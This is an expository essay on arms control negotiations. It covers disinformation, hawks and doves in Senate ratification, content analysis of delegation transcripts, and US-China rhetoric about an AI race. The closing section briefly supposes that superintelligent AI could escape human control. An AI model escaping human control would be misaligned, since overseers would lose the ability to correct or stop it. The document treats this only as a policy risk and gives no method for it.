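Reporters came to Helsinki from around the world when SALT opened, but many left within weeks because the delegations told them almost nothing. Anderson (2021), in *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment Part II*, contrasts this secrecy with the conditions the next American and Russian negotiators will face. Twitter had about 30 million monthly users when the two countries negotiated New START in 2009 and 2010, and 353 million by late 2020. During the 2020 talks, a senior Russian diplomat tweeted that the American negotiators were "professional cheaters". Anderson, who works at the US National Defense University, expects Russian state media to spread false stories about future talks whenever Moscow thinks they will help its position.

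Private companies now also sell detailed satellite photographs, which outside researchers have used to count Chinese missile submarines and to find evidence that a North Korean missile test had failed. Such photographs could help with verification. But Anderson warns that a government whose forces become easier to find may build more weapons rather than limit them, and that propagandists can doctor images or select misleading ones.

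In his article for Inkstick, Anderson recommends that Washington form a team of public affairs and disinformation specialists before talks begin, post actively and creatively on social media, and improve its dull and outdated web pages on arms control. Correcting a false claim that the United States has broken a treaty carries little risk for the negotiators. Commenting on the bargaining itself is riskier, because each post can become another position that they have to defend. A team that followed Anderson's advice would therefore need a rule about which subjects to avoid. He gives no example of disinformation that changed the outcome of an arms control negotiation, so it is unclear how much danger such disinformation poses.

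### When publicity helps

Publicity is least harmful when it comes after a private bargain. Once Nixon had announced the May 1971 formula on television, the Soviets could not easily return to demanding a separate agreement on defences, and Nixon could not easily refuse to negotiate a defence agreement alongside the offensive limits. Publishing the terms also lets outsiders check whether governments are keeping them, and gives legislators who must approve a treaty less reason to suspect a hidden deal.

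A public promise may also be harder to break than a private one. Kennedy's June 1963 pledge on atmospheric tests gave his critics a clear standard to hold him to. But voters may punish a broken promise of restraint less than an abandoned threat. In a 2015 survey experiment, Levy and colleagues found that an American president lost support both by abandoning a threat to intervene in a conflict and by intervening after promising to stay out. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021 and found that the president lost support only by abandoning the threat.

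Arms control depends mostly on promises of restraint, so if the newer result is right, a leader's public promise alone gives a rival little protection. A treaty adds legal obligations and often inspections. Neither experiment tested whether voters would punish a leader for breaking a treaty.

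## Winning approval at home: hawks, doves and ratification

An American president who signs a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve it, so 34 senators can block it. Audience costs matter less at this stage, because the main question is whether the deal is safe. Most senators and voters know far less than the president about the rival's weapons and intentions, so they consider who is recommending the deal.

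A hawk is a leader seen as preferring toughness toward the rival, and a dove is one seen as preferring accommodation. President Nixon had built his career on anticommunism, so few Americans could accuse him of being soft on communists when he visited Beijing in February 1972. This gave rise to the saying that only Nixon could go to China. Advice is more informative when it goes against the adviser's known leanings. Voters can assume that a hawk would avoid a deal with an enemy unless it was a good one, but a dove might want even a bad one.

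### The hawk's advantage among voters

Mattes and Weeks (2018) tested this idea on 1,200 Americans in April and May 2017. They read about an imaginary president in 2027, randomly described as a hawk or a dove and as a Democrat or a Republican. In the scenario, relations with China were very tense, especially in the Arctic. The president withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises there in half of the versions, and kept the existing policy in the other half.

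The conciliatory gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dovish president and by 12 for a hawkish one, compared with keeping to the existing policy. The participants then learned how China had responded. If China took advantage of the gesture, they punished both presidents, but the dove more. If China responded in a friendly way, they rewarded the hawk but still punished the dove.

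Participants were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when it came from a hawk. They also came to see the conciliatory hawk as a moderate. The difference in confidence cannot fully explain the results, since a friendly Chinese response should have shown that the dove had judged correctly.

*The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz, 2005) models how such a gesture comes about. Two states that distrust each other try to learn, over two periods, whether they can cooperate, and one may have to take a risk before it knows what the other wants. A hawk is less inclined to take that risk, but taking it moves him toward the political centre, where the deciding voters are. This fits the experiment's finding about moderation. Doves, by contrast, have an incentive to sound tougher than they are.

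In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) describe the earlier evidence for the saying that only Nixon could go to China as mixed. Their own experiment shows that hawks have more freedom to conciliate, but it doesn't show whether they use it. The experiment also tested a one-sided gesture, and voters might judge a treaty differently because the rival must also make concessions.

### Buying an endorsement

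Voters seldom follow treaties closely. Just before the Senate voted on New START in December 2010, a Pew survey found that most Americans supported the treaty but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, therefore concentrate on Congress. In their model, the president knows whether the rival will keep its side of a treaty, and so does a legislator who specialises in defence. The senator whose vote decides the outcome does not know. Each of them values a policy at

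(1 − *m*) + *gm*/(*m* + *r*)

Here *m* is the share of resources their own country spends on its military, and *r* is the share the rival spends. The first term is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of international influence, multiplied by *g*, which is how much the person cares about influence. Hawks have a higher *g* than doves.

Suppose both countries spend 0.2 and a treaty would require both to cut to 0.1, but a rival that cheats stays at 0.2. With *g* at 0.45 for a dove and 1.2 for a hawk, the formula gives these values:

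| | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 1.025 | 1.125 | 1.050 |
| Hawk | 1.400 | 1.500 | 1.300 |

The dove does better with the treaty even if the rival cheats, because he wanted to spend less on weapons anyway, while the hawk does better only if the rival complies. Senators can therefore infer that the treaty is safe if a hawkish president signs it, but not if a dove does. A deciding senator who is as hawkish as the hawk in the table will vote for a dove's treaty only if he thinks the chance of compliance is above 50 percent.

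The dovish president can solve this problem by winning the endorsement of the defence specialist, who knows whether the treaty is safe and would not want an unsafe one. But the specialist can ask for a concession in return. Suppose he has the hawk's preferences, belongs to the other party and would gain 0.15 from the president's defeat. Blocking a safe treaty is then worth 1.55 to him and ratifying it only 1.50, so the president must offer a concession worth at least 0.05. An unsafe treaty would require a concession worth 0.25, which the president would not offer because he would gain only 0.025 from the treaty. Senators who can see the concession can therefore tell whether the treaty is safe, so the endorsement is informative even if everyone knows how the president obtained it.

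Kreps and her co-authors call this concession to senators the "ratification premium". It usually consists of military spending that the treaty does not limit, since a senator who accepted an unrelated favour would have trouble arguing that the treaty was safe. The aggressive underground test programme that the Joint Chiefs demanded in 1963 was a similar concession, but to the military. Because of such concessions, a treaty may reduce a country's total military effort by much less than its limits alone would.

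Partisanship makes the specialist demand more for his endorsement. If he would gain 0.3 from the president's defeat, he would demand 0.2 for endorsing a safe treaty. The dove gains only 0.1 from that treaty, so he would do better to give up the treaty.

### New START in 2010

The best comparison for New START is the Moscow Treaty, which President George W. Bush signed with Russia in 2002 after five months of negotiation. It limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads and relied on an older treaty's inspections. Senator John Kerry, a Democrat, complained that it was flimsy, but the Senate approved it 95 to 0.

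President Obama's treaty lowered the limit to 1,550 warheads and set up new inspections. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it carried, so by some counts it cut less than Bush's. But Obama had called for a world without nuclear weapons, and the Republican senator Jeff Sessions argued that people with this philosophy could not be effective negotiators. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy in Obama's White House, later told Kreps that Bush could have asked senators to trust him, but they did not trust Obama to have made the best deal.

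The Democrats held 57 Senate seats, and Obama needed at least nine Republican votes for New START. The Republicans left most of the bargaining to Jon Kyl, their second-ranking senator and a longtime opponent of arms control treaties. Administration officials had at least 30 exchanges with him between August 2009 and November 2010. When Obama submitted the treaty in May 2010, he promised $80 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear weapons programme. He added $4.1 billion after the Republicans made large gains in that November's elections.

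Kyl still refused to support the treaty. Obama kept the money on offer and won over another conservative Republican, Bob Corker. Secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs also endorsed the treaty. On 22 December the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, six more than the treaty needed. About a third of the Republicans who voted were in favour.

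Obama had to offer a lot to win approval for a treaty that was no more ambitious than Bush's in several respects, as the model predicts for a dove. But he also faced different conditions from Bush, since Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008 and the new inspection rules gave senators more to examine. Partisanship could explain much of the opposition, and Kreps and colleagues concede that its effects are hard to distinguish from those of hawkishness. Kyl's refusal also fits the model poorly, since he was the specialist other Republicans relied on and Obama had offered him a great deal. The other endorsements may have mattered more than the money.

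Obama agreed that the weapons needed modernising, so it is hard to say how much of the $84 billion was a premium. The same problem arises with President Nixon, who also made concessions to win support for SALT I in 1972. *Politics over Promise* (Miller, 1984) reports that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and the Joint Chiefs made their support conditional on a broad programme of new weapons, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Kissinger later said that the administration was "determined to do" these things anyway, and Nixon had asked for extra Trident money before he signed the agreements. The Senate approved the treaty on missile defences by 88 to 2. Hawks therefore make concessions too, but they are more likely to want the weapons they promise.

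### SALT II and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

President Carter looked like a dove well before he signed SALT II in June 1979. In his inaugural address he promised a step toward eliminating all nuclear weapons, and he later cancelled the B-1 bomber. Two days after the 1978 elections, Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for his National Security Council, estimated that the treaty would need the votes of 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

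The Joint Chiefs agreed to support the treaty, but Carter also needed a senator whom sceptics trusted. Henry Jackson, a leading Democratic hawk, compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, had presidential ambitions and publicly opposed the treaty. Carter's advisers turned to Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat with a reputation as a military expert.

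In August 1979 Nunn and two colleagues asked for military spending increases of at least 4 to 5 percent after inflation, compared with the 3 percent Carter had requested. Carter resisted at first, conceded part of the increase in October and on 12 December announced a rise of about 4 percent. Carter also risked losing votes on the left, where three senators had warned him in March not to violate the spirit of the treaty by adding weapons it did not cover.

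Nunn's endorsement then became harder to win. Late that summer, a dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba delayed the hearings and raised doubts about American intelligence. On 17 December Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to Carter that the United States was slipping behind the Soviet Union militarily. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration.

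Kreps and her co-authors believe Carter nearly succeeded. They quote the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who thought the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in mid to late August. That is possible, but the Foreign Relations Committee backed the treaty in November by only 9 votes to 6, short of two-thirds. Miller adds that once the strength of public opposition became clear, even sympathetic senators were glad to avoid a vote.

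President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it by 48 votes to 51 on 13 October 1999. Every Democrat who voted yes or no supported it, but only 7 percent of the Republicans did.

In January 1996, three years earlier and under the same president, the Senate had approved START II, a treaty on long-range weapons, by 87 votes to 4, with 91 percent of voting Republicans in favor. Republicans controlled the Senate both times, but a Republican president, George H.W. Bush, had signed START II. This comparison suggests that who signed a treaty matters more than who is president when the Senate votes. It is not conclusive, because many senators doubted that the United States could detect small secret tests or maintain its own warheads without testing. The Senate had also tried Clinton on impeachment charges earlier in 1999, which may have made Republicans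 more eager to see him defeated.

Clinton had tried to build support for the test ban by promising a costly programme to maintain American warheads without test explosions, and the Joint Chiefs endorsed the treaty. But he failed to win over leading Republican specialists. Richard Lugar, who had helped to lead American efforts to dismantle former Soviet weapons, announced that he would vote against the treaty. Clinton also had little time to bargain, because Republican leaders scheduled the vote at less than two weeks' notice, after a two-year wait for hearings.

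Presidents who cannot make the concessions needed to win the votes of two-thirds of the Senate may avoid seeking them. Obama did not submit the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a treaty, and Trump could leave it without asking the Senate.

### When the rival is a dictatorship

Goldfien argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025) that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. A dictator does not need to convince voters that a deal is safe, so a dovish dictator can pursue one openly. In Goldfien's theory, hawks are therefore better placed to make peace in democracies and doves in dictatorships, so foreign governments should prefer to negotiate with democratic hawks, who can win approval at home, and autocratic doves, who are eager to cooperate. Mao Zedong told Nixon that he "preferred rightists". In July 1986, Nixon encouraged Gorbachev to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for a more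 dovish president.

Goldfien's main example besides Reagan and Gorbachev is the peace between Israel and Egypt. In 1975 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, complained that Israel lacked a leader who could guide its public. Menachem Begin, who became Israel's prime minister in 1977, was a hard-liner, so when he offered to withdraw from most of the Sinai Peninsula, many Israelis concluded that there was no alternative. Sadat continued the talks even when his foreign ministers resigned, and his security forces broke up student protests against his visit to Jerusalem. The two leaders reached the Camp David accords in 1978, and 75 percent of Israelis supported them shortly before the Israeli parliament voted.

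Both of Goldfien's cases pair a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove, and both succeeded. They show how such a pair can make peace, but not that other pairs do worse. Even without competitive elections, dictators face dangers at home. Egyptian soldiers who opposed the peace with Israel assassinated Sadat in 1981. According to Miller, Soviet officials told the Carter administration that Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" to get an earlier arms accord and could not easily depart from it. Goldfien argues that senior officials in a dictatorship know enough to judge a deal for themselves, so a hawk would have no advantage in convincing them. That may be right, but well-informed officials can still object to a concession, as Gorbachev's generals did.

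*Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* argues instead that a rival will concede more to a dove who faces a hawkish opposition, because the rival wants to keep the dove in office. Carter faced such an opposition in March 1977, when he proposed much deeper cuts than the two sides had been discussing, but the Soviets turned him down. This is only one case, and the Soviets had other reasons to dislike the proposal. Even if a rival does concede more, the president may still have to make further concessions at home, because senators can make new demands after he has signed.

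### Speaking to the Senate and to the rival

A president who sounds conciliatory toward a rival may have more trouble winning over the Senate, as Obama did. Sounding tougher may not help a dove much, because reputations take years to form. Participants in Mattes and Weeks's experiment judged presidents by their reputations, not by a single speech. Carter's increase in military spending at the end of 1979 did not stop Nunn from complaining about American weakness five days later.

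Even a Republican president can be vulnerable if a rival in his own party is more hawkish. In 1976, President Gerald Ford stopped using the word "détente" and put the nearly finished SALT II treaty on hold when Reagan was challenging him for the Republican nomination. Ford later regretted the decision, which Miller believes helped delay the signing by several years.

Promises that reassure the Senate can also alarm the other side. On 18 December 2010, four days before the vote on New START, Obama wrote to senators that the treaty would not limit missile defence and that the United States was going ahead with defences in Europe. Russia had declared when it signed the treaty that April that it might withdraw if American missile defences grew enough to threaten its nuclear forces. President Dmitry Medvedev repeated the warning in November 2011, but Russia stayed in the treaty.

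Moscow seems to have been less worried about the extra military spending. Kreps and her co-authors found no sign that Soviet or Russian leaders objected to the increases that Carter and Obama offered, although the study relies mainly on American sources. Moscow may have expected Washington to spend more on weapons that the treaties did not limit, since it was modernising its own arsenal. Missile defence worried Russia more, because defences that could stop its missiles would have made it riskier to accept a limit on warheads.

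## Tone inside the talks: content analysis and simulated negotiations

Delegations do most of the talking in arms control, sometimes for years, and official note-takers record what they say. Since the early 1970s, political scientists have used these records to study whether friendly or hostile language in the talks is associated with progress. They use content analysis, in which trained readers called coders sort each statement into a category by fixed rules and count the statements in each category.

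Harris (1996) points out in *Content analysis in negotiation research* that most research on bargaining had measured only the outcome or asked participants afterwards how it went. Participants forget things and judge their own conduct with some bias. Content analysis avoids these problems, but it is slow. With one elaborate system, a highly trained coder often needed a full day to code a 35-minute transcript.

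### How coders turn a transcript into numbers

The most thoroughly researched system is Bargaining Process Analysis, which the political scientists P. Terrence Hopmann and Charles Walcott developed with colleagues in the 1970s. Coders take each utterance by itself and put it in one of 13 categories:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Substantive | Proposals, accommodations (concessions), retractions |
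| Strategic | Commitments, threats, promises |
| Task | Agreements, disagreements, questions, answers |
| Affective | Friendly remarks, hostile remarks |
| Procedural | Other statements that keep the talks moving |

*Bargaining Within and Between Alliances on MBFR* (Hopmann, 1978) defines a commitment as a firm statement that the negotiator will not compromise beyond a certain point. A threat adds a penalty for refusing, even if it is only an end to the talks. A promise offers a reward for agreeing. Both threats and promises can make a deal worth signing, but Hopmann thought promises were less likely to provoke hostility.

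Researchers often reduce the categories to two. Druckman (2017), in *Stages, Turning Points, and Crises*, a reprint of a 1986 article, counts commitments, threats, retractions and accusations as "hard", and proposals, accommodations, promises and praise as "soft". The share of hard statements in the total of both is called "percent hard". Here is how a coder might treat three invented sentences:

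| Statement | Category | Hard or soft |
|---|---|---|
| "We thank the other delegation for its constructive paper." | Friendly remark | Soft |
| "We can accept six inspections a year instead of eight." | Accommodation | Soft |
| "If you refuse six, we will resume testing in May." | Threat | Hard |

This speech scores 33 percent hard. Without the thanks it would score 50 percent, and with an accusation in their place it would score 67 percent, even though the offer would be the same. The thanks count as much as giving up two inspections. Because the measure combines tone with terms, a negotiator who politely refuses to make concessions will score as hard.

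To check the coding, researchers have several people code the same transcript independently. Suppose two coders agree on 80 of 100 statements, and each labels 70 of them soft and 30 hard. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

(0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The coders have therefore achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance. Walcott and Hopmann instead reported correlations between coders, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 across the 13 categories and averaged 0.92. Harris calls this impressive for such a complex system. But a correlation shows only that coders' judgments rise and fall together. If one coder found exactly twice as many threats as another in every session, their counts would correlate perfectly.

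### The test-ban and seabed talks

Hopmann first applied the method to the negotiations that preceded the 1963 test ban. In a 1976 study, he and King used the two-category version and found that the sides tended to answer concessions with concessions.

Hopmann and Smith (1977), in *An Application of a Richardson Process Model*, then borrowed a set of equations that the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson had devised for arms races. In its simplest form, the equation for the American delegation is

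change in *U* = *kS* − *aU* + *g*

*U* is how hard the American statements are and *S* is how hard the Soviet ones are. *k* measures how strongly the Americans react to the Soviets, *a* is their tendency to calm down by themselves, and *g* is the grievance they bring to the talks. Suppose both sides have a *k* of 0.3, an *a* of 0.5 and a *g* of 4. Each will settle at 20 percent hard. If a crisis elsewhere raises *g* to 6 for both, they will settle at 30 percent. If *g* stays at 4 but *k* rises to 0.4 for both, they will settle at 40 percent.

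Those figures are only illustrations. In all four versions of the model that Hopmann and Smith tested, the other side's behaviour explained more of each delegation's behaviour than any other variable. This is good evidence that the delegations were reacting to each other, but a ranking of variables does not show how much a softer Soviet speech softened the American reply. Both delegations may also have been reacting to the same outside events, such as the Cuban missile crisis, which took place during the talks. Druckman cites work by Hopmann and Smith showing that hard and soft bargaining over the test ban varied with international tension.

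Hard language late in the talks was not necessarily a sign of failure. The political scientist Lloyd Jensen found that the two sides' positions sometimes moved apart as a test ban came closer, and Hopmann suggests that the last concessions are often the hardest to make. In any case, higher-level envoys in Moscow, rather than the delegations in Geneva, settled the treaty.

Hopmann's *Bargaining in Arms Control Negotiations* (1974) covers the Geneva talks of 1969 and 1970 on a treaty to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed. In several of the four phases, the ratio of agreement to disagreement tended to be higher when bargaining was softer and when discussion was businesslike rather than emotional. The article describes the support for these links as limited. That support is also partly circular, because coders found the agreements and the soft remarks in the same speeches, and a delegate who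 accepts a proposal will often praise it too. The nuclear powers settled their differences fairly quickly and then argued for much longer with the states that had no nuclear weapons, so a study of only how the superpowers spoke to each other would have missed the main dispute.

### The Spanish bases

The most detailed figures come from negotiations between Spain and the United States over American military bases, which ran from November 1974 to January 1976. The two governments were friendly and the talks did not limit weapons, but Druckman had nearly complete records of the formal sessions. His coders scored 22 sessions. Separately, he used a chronology of events to classify seven of them as crises, four as turning points and eleven as neither.

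Sessions with harder language were more often crises (a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match), but the overall hardness of one session barely predicted whether the next would be a crisis (−0.07). The gap in hardness between the two delegations predicted this better (0.45). It averaged 40 percentage points in the session before a crisis, 31 before an ordinary session and 9 before a turning point.

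Druckman argues that the softer delegation, usually the American one, hardened when its counterpart did not respond, and that the talks then deadlocked. In 1990 he and a colleague tested ten models of how negotiators respond to each other against seven international negotiations. In the model that fit best, negotiators react to the difference between their own last move and the other side's. If this is right, delegates quickly notice when the other side does not return their restraint, which is a problem for Osgood's advice to keep making conciliatory gestures for a considerable time.

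The Spanish result is weaker than it looks. Druckman tested five measures as predictors of crises, and only the gap was statistically significant. Even if none of the five were related to crises, there would be a 23 percent chance of at least one significant result, assuming the tests were independent. The coders, who scored the Spanish as harder, were also Americans who knew which country was speaking, and Druckman acknowledged that this could have biased the results.

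Events outside the talks did more than the delegates' language to end the deadlocks. Spain wanted to join NATO or get an American security guarantee, while the United States wanted little more than to renew the existing agreement. The talks recovered three times, first after President Ford and Kissinger visited Madrid, then after Kissinger and the Spanish foreign minister drew up a framework in private, and again after the Spanish dictator, Francisco Franco, died.

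### Simulated talks under tension and détente

Hopmann and Walcott (1973) argued in *Trends in International Persuasion* that arms negotiators become more businesslike and less emotional as international tension falls. Transcripts alone cannot show whether tension makes negotiators hostile or whether governments that do not want a treaty produce both the tension and the hostility. An experiment can separate these explanations because the researcher sets the level of tension in the simulated world.

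In a 1976 experiment, students played the delegates in a simulated arms control negotiation, set against a background of either international tension or détente. Under tension, the players were more hostile, bargained harder and were less successful at reaching agreement. No player represented a government that had already decided for or against a treaty, so the background itself probably made the difference. The researchers varied the international background rather than the way delegates spoke, so the experiment supports the view that a calmer world helps negotiators, but is weaker evidence on whether a polite negotiator gets more than a rude one.

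Hopmann and Walcott also examined the idea that stress makes negotiators less flexible. Druckman tested this in the Spanish talks with an index that runs from 0, when every statement falls in one category, to 1, when statements are spread evenly across all of them. The index averaged 0.54 during crises and 0.67 afterwards. The lower average during crises fits the theory, but with so few sessions the difference could easily be due to chance.

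There is some evidence that simulations resemble real talks. Nimet Beriker and Druckman simulated the Lausanne peace negotiations of 1922 and 1923 and used content analysis to compare the simulation with the original. Harris reports that they found considerable correspondence between the two. However, participants in such simulations work from scenarios written with the real talks in mind.

### Anger, threats and warnings

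Psychologists have come closer to testing tone by itself, since they can keep the offers fixed and change only the accompanying emotion. In 2004 Gerben van Kleef and two colleagues had Dutch students sell mobile phones over a computer network. The buyer was a program that made everyone the same offers, but some students read that he was angry and others that he was happy. The students conceded more to the angry buyer than to the happy one because they inferred from his anger that he would not raise his offer much further.

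In a 2011 paper, Marwan Sinaceur, van Kleef and colleagues separated anger from threats in three similar experiments. Anger won concessions partly because people took it as an implied threat, and explicit threats won more concessions than anger did. Participants thought a negotiator who made threats was more poised than one who was only angry. This suggests that a government that has decided to make a threat should state the penalty without adding insults.

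Kopelman, Rosette and Thompson (2005), in *The three faces of Eve*, found advantages in friendliness. They had negotiators deliberately display positive, negative or neutral emotions. In a face-to-face dispute, those who displayed positive emotion were more likely to get a future business relationship written into the contract. In another experiment, managers were more likely to accept a final offer from a friendly negotiator than from an unpleasant one. The results of the two lines of research may differ partly because someone who can refuse a deal has less reason to put up with rudeness.

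Later experiments found other limits to anger as a negotiating tactic. In 2010 Hajo Adam and colleagues found that European Americans conceded more to an angry opponent, while Asians and Asian Americans conceded less. In 2012 van Kleef and two colleagues found that people who gave way to an angry counterpart were inclined to retaliate covertly afterwards. A rival state that resents how it was treated might similarly evade an arms agreement, although these experiments did not test that.

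Bargaining theorists distinguish a threat from a warning, which predicts harm that the speaker will not cause. Vice President Pence was claiming to give a warning when he called his remark about Libya "more of a fact". Some coding systems separate threats from warnings, but one that Harris reviews combines them. Studies that use that system cannot show whether warnings provoke less resistance than threats.

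### From students to delegations

Some researchers have recruited participants with more experience than undergraduates. Druckman (1992), in *The Situational Levers of Negotiating Flexibility*, used young scientists and trainee diplomats in a simulated conference on environmental rules, but he warned that a simulation cannot reproduce all the pressures on real negotiators and their staffs.

Instructions from home can leave delegates little room to respond to tone. *Students Learn Valuable Diplomacy Lessons In Arms Control Simulation* (Erath, 2026) describes an April 2026 exercise in Washington in which students played the five recognised nuclear powers and negotiated an imaginary treaty on artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems. All five teams agreed in general that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they failed to finish the treaty in two and a half hours,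 mainly because they disagreed about verification. Several students thought they could have agreed fairly easily without their imaginary governments. This was a single teaching exercise with no comparison group, but it suggests that friendly delegates can fail to agree when their instructions conflict.

The students spent most of their opening session reading formal statements of national positions, as real delegates often do. A coder gives such a speech the same weight as a serious exchange. *The Role of Process in Arms Control Negotiations*, a study of the test-ban and SALT I talks, argues that formal negotiations make compromise harder because face-to-face talks increase delegates' concern for status and reputation. If so, the official transcript will make governments look less flexible than they are. It may also leave out the decisive move, such as the offer Kissinger made privately to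 Dobrynin in January 1971, between two rounds of the SALT talks. Druckman had less reason to worry about this in the Spanish case because delegates told him the formal sessions reflected what had happened in private.

In *The Practices of Strategic Arms Control Negotiations*, Alecsandru (2020) objects that the bargaining theory associated with Schelling neglects politics and the relationships between negotiators. In her view, how much leaders trust each other affects which inspections they will accept. Because Bargaining Process Analysis treats each statement separately, it will not easily detect trust that builds up over months. The meaning of a statement can also depend on whether it comes from a trusted colleague or a stranger.

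The shortage of treaties is harder to overcome than any problem with the coding. The test-ban talks produced a great many statements but only one treaty, so coding more statements cannot show how often soft bargaining succeeds. Researchers also need failed talks for comparison. NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiating over troop cuts in Central Europe in October 1973. Hopmann found the talks largely stalemated four years later, and they ended in 1989 without a treaty. His model includes a case in which no terms would leave both sides better off, and one side could make every concession it was able to and still get no positive response.

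## What governments say about AI: a race to win or a danger to share

An arms agreement needs terms that leave both sides better off than having no agreement. For AI, whether such terms exist depends on what the United States and China think they are competing for. If the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would permanently dominate the others, neither has much reason to accept limits while it might still win. But if such AI could escape human control, each country would suffer from the other's recklessness, and limits on both could be worth having. American leaders have mostly described a race. Chinese leaders also compete, but they talk more about cooperation and keeping AI under human control.

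### The argument that talk helped create the race

The worry that race talk is itself dangerous goes back at least to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). The Cambridge researchers distinguished the risks of a real race from the risks of describing AI development as one. They thought such risks included developers cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also thought the talk had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

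Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, arguing that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument, with the added point that the companies actually racing are mostly American and are racing each other. Many people who promote the story also gain from it, through investments or lighter regulation.

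In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say they think China is not yet racing to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel forced to if Washington keeps insisting that a race is on. China might then win, the rivalry might lead to war, or humans might lose control of AI whichever country was ahead. As evidence that neither country is fully racing, they point out that AI research is far less secret than early nuclear research was. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its export limits, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to China under certain conditions.

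In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should win the AI race first and fix safety problems later. He argues that when one country loosens its safety rules, it gives the other a reason to do the same, and both end up less safe.

Accounts of Chinese rhetoric differ. Abiri quotes President Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 to take "the high ground" in critical AI technologies, and calling AI a strategic technology in April 2025. Rendall and his co-authors find little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Both can be right, because Xi was talking about chips, software and industrial strength, and a country can compete hard for those without believing that whoever reaches superintelligence first wins.

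### What a rival learns from race talk

President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president secretly willing to accept limits could say the same to please American voters, so the statement should give China little information about his intentions.

Chip restrictions are more informative than slogans because they are expensive. Abiri cites a forecast that new limits on sales to China would cost Nvidia $8 billion in one quarter of 2025. When China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, attacked American AI policy in July 2023, he objected to American actions rather than slogans. He complained that "a certain developed country" was obstructing other countries' technology and forming exclusive clubs.

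Words can still matter when a government explains what a restriction is for. If Washington says it withholds chips because China might use them to build weapons, Chinese leaders can imagine a deal that would end the restriction. If Washington says it wants to keep China behind permanently, as race rhetoric implies, Chinese leaders face Pauly's assurance dilemma and have nothing to gain by complying.

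### What race talk does to regulation

The best evidence for the critics' argument comes from domestic politics. When Trump took office in 2025, he cancelled President Biden's order on AI safety and described its requirements as a threat to American technological leadership. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing that year, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. OpenAI warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and argued that state laws could undermine national security.

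Companies seem to have supplied some of this language. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses linked unrestricted AI development to American values, and several senators then made the same link. That sequence fits the argument that companies spread the idea, though it does not prove that the senators learned it at the hearings.

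Appeals to the AI race do not always persuade lawmakers. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. Other politicians have used the same rivalry to argue for safeguards. In his farewell address, Biden said that America had to lead China in AI, but that AI could create new threats without safeguards.

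The Chinese evidence is thinner. In July 2023 China dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, but it kept security assessments and strict political controls on content. Abiri thinks competition was part of the reason for dropping the plan, though he admits that outsiders have to guess at Beijing's motives. Even if competition did weaken Chinese rules in 2023, the government was still planning new ones in November 2026, when its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

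Abiri also attributes weak international agreements to the race. The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 committed only to meeting again. Rivalry may have contributed, but governments would have struggled anyway to write binding limits for a technology they had only begun learning to test.

### What race talk does to spending

A simple example illustrates the warning from Rendall and his co-authors. Suppose that each country spends 20 units on AI for its own reasons, plus half of what it believes the other spends. If both judge correctly, each spends 40. Now suppose that talk of a race leads American officials to overestimate Chinese spending by half. The United States would then spend 56 and China 48. The false belief would become partly true, because China would respond to higher American spending by raising its own by a fifth.

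The result depends on how strongly China reacts. If China adds only a tenth of what the United States spends, the same mistake raises American spending from about 32 to 38 but leaves Chinese spending between 23 and 24. In that case, the race story leads the United States to waste money but does not create a Chinese competitor.

Nobody has measured this reaction. According to Abiri, private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and only $9.3 billion in China. But those figures leave out state spending, and American export controls prevented Chinese companies from buying the best chips. Private investment may therefore have been lower in China because the country was not racing, or because its companies could not buy the chips they would have needed to race.

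Spending announcements are no better as evidence. In January 2025 Trump unveiled Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI and its partners to build AI infrastructure, and within days the Bank of China announced a trillion yuan for the AI industry. The bank could hardly have prepared such a large programme in a few days, so it was probably not reacting to Stargate, despite the timing. Stargate's spending has also lagged far behind the announced amount.

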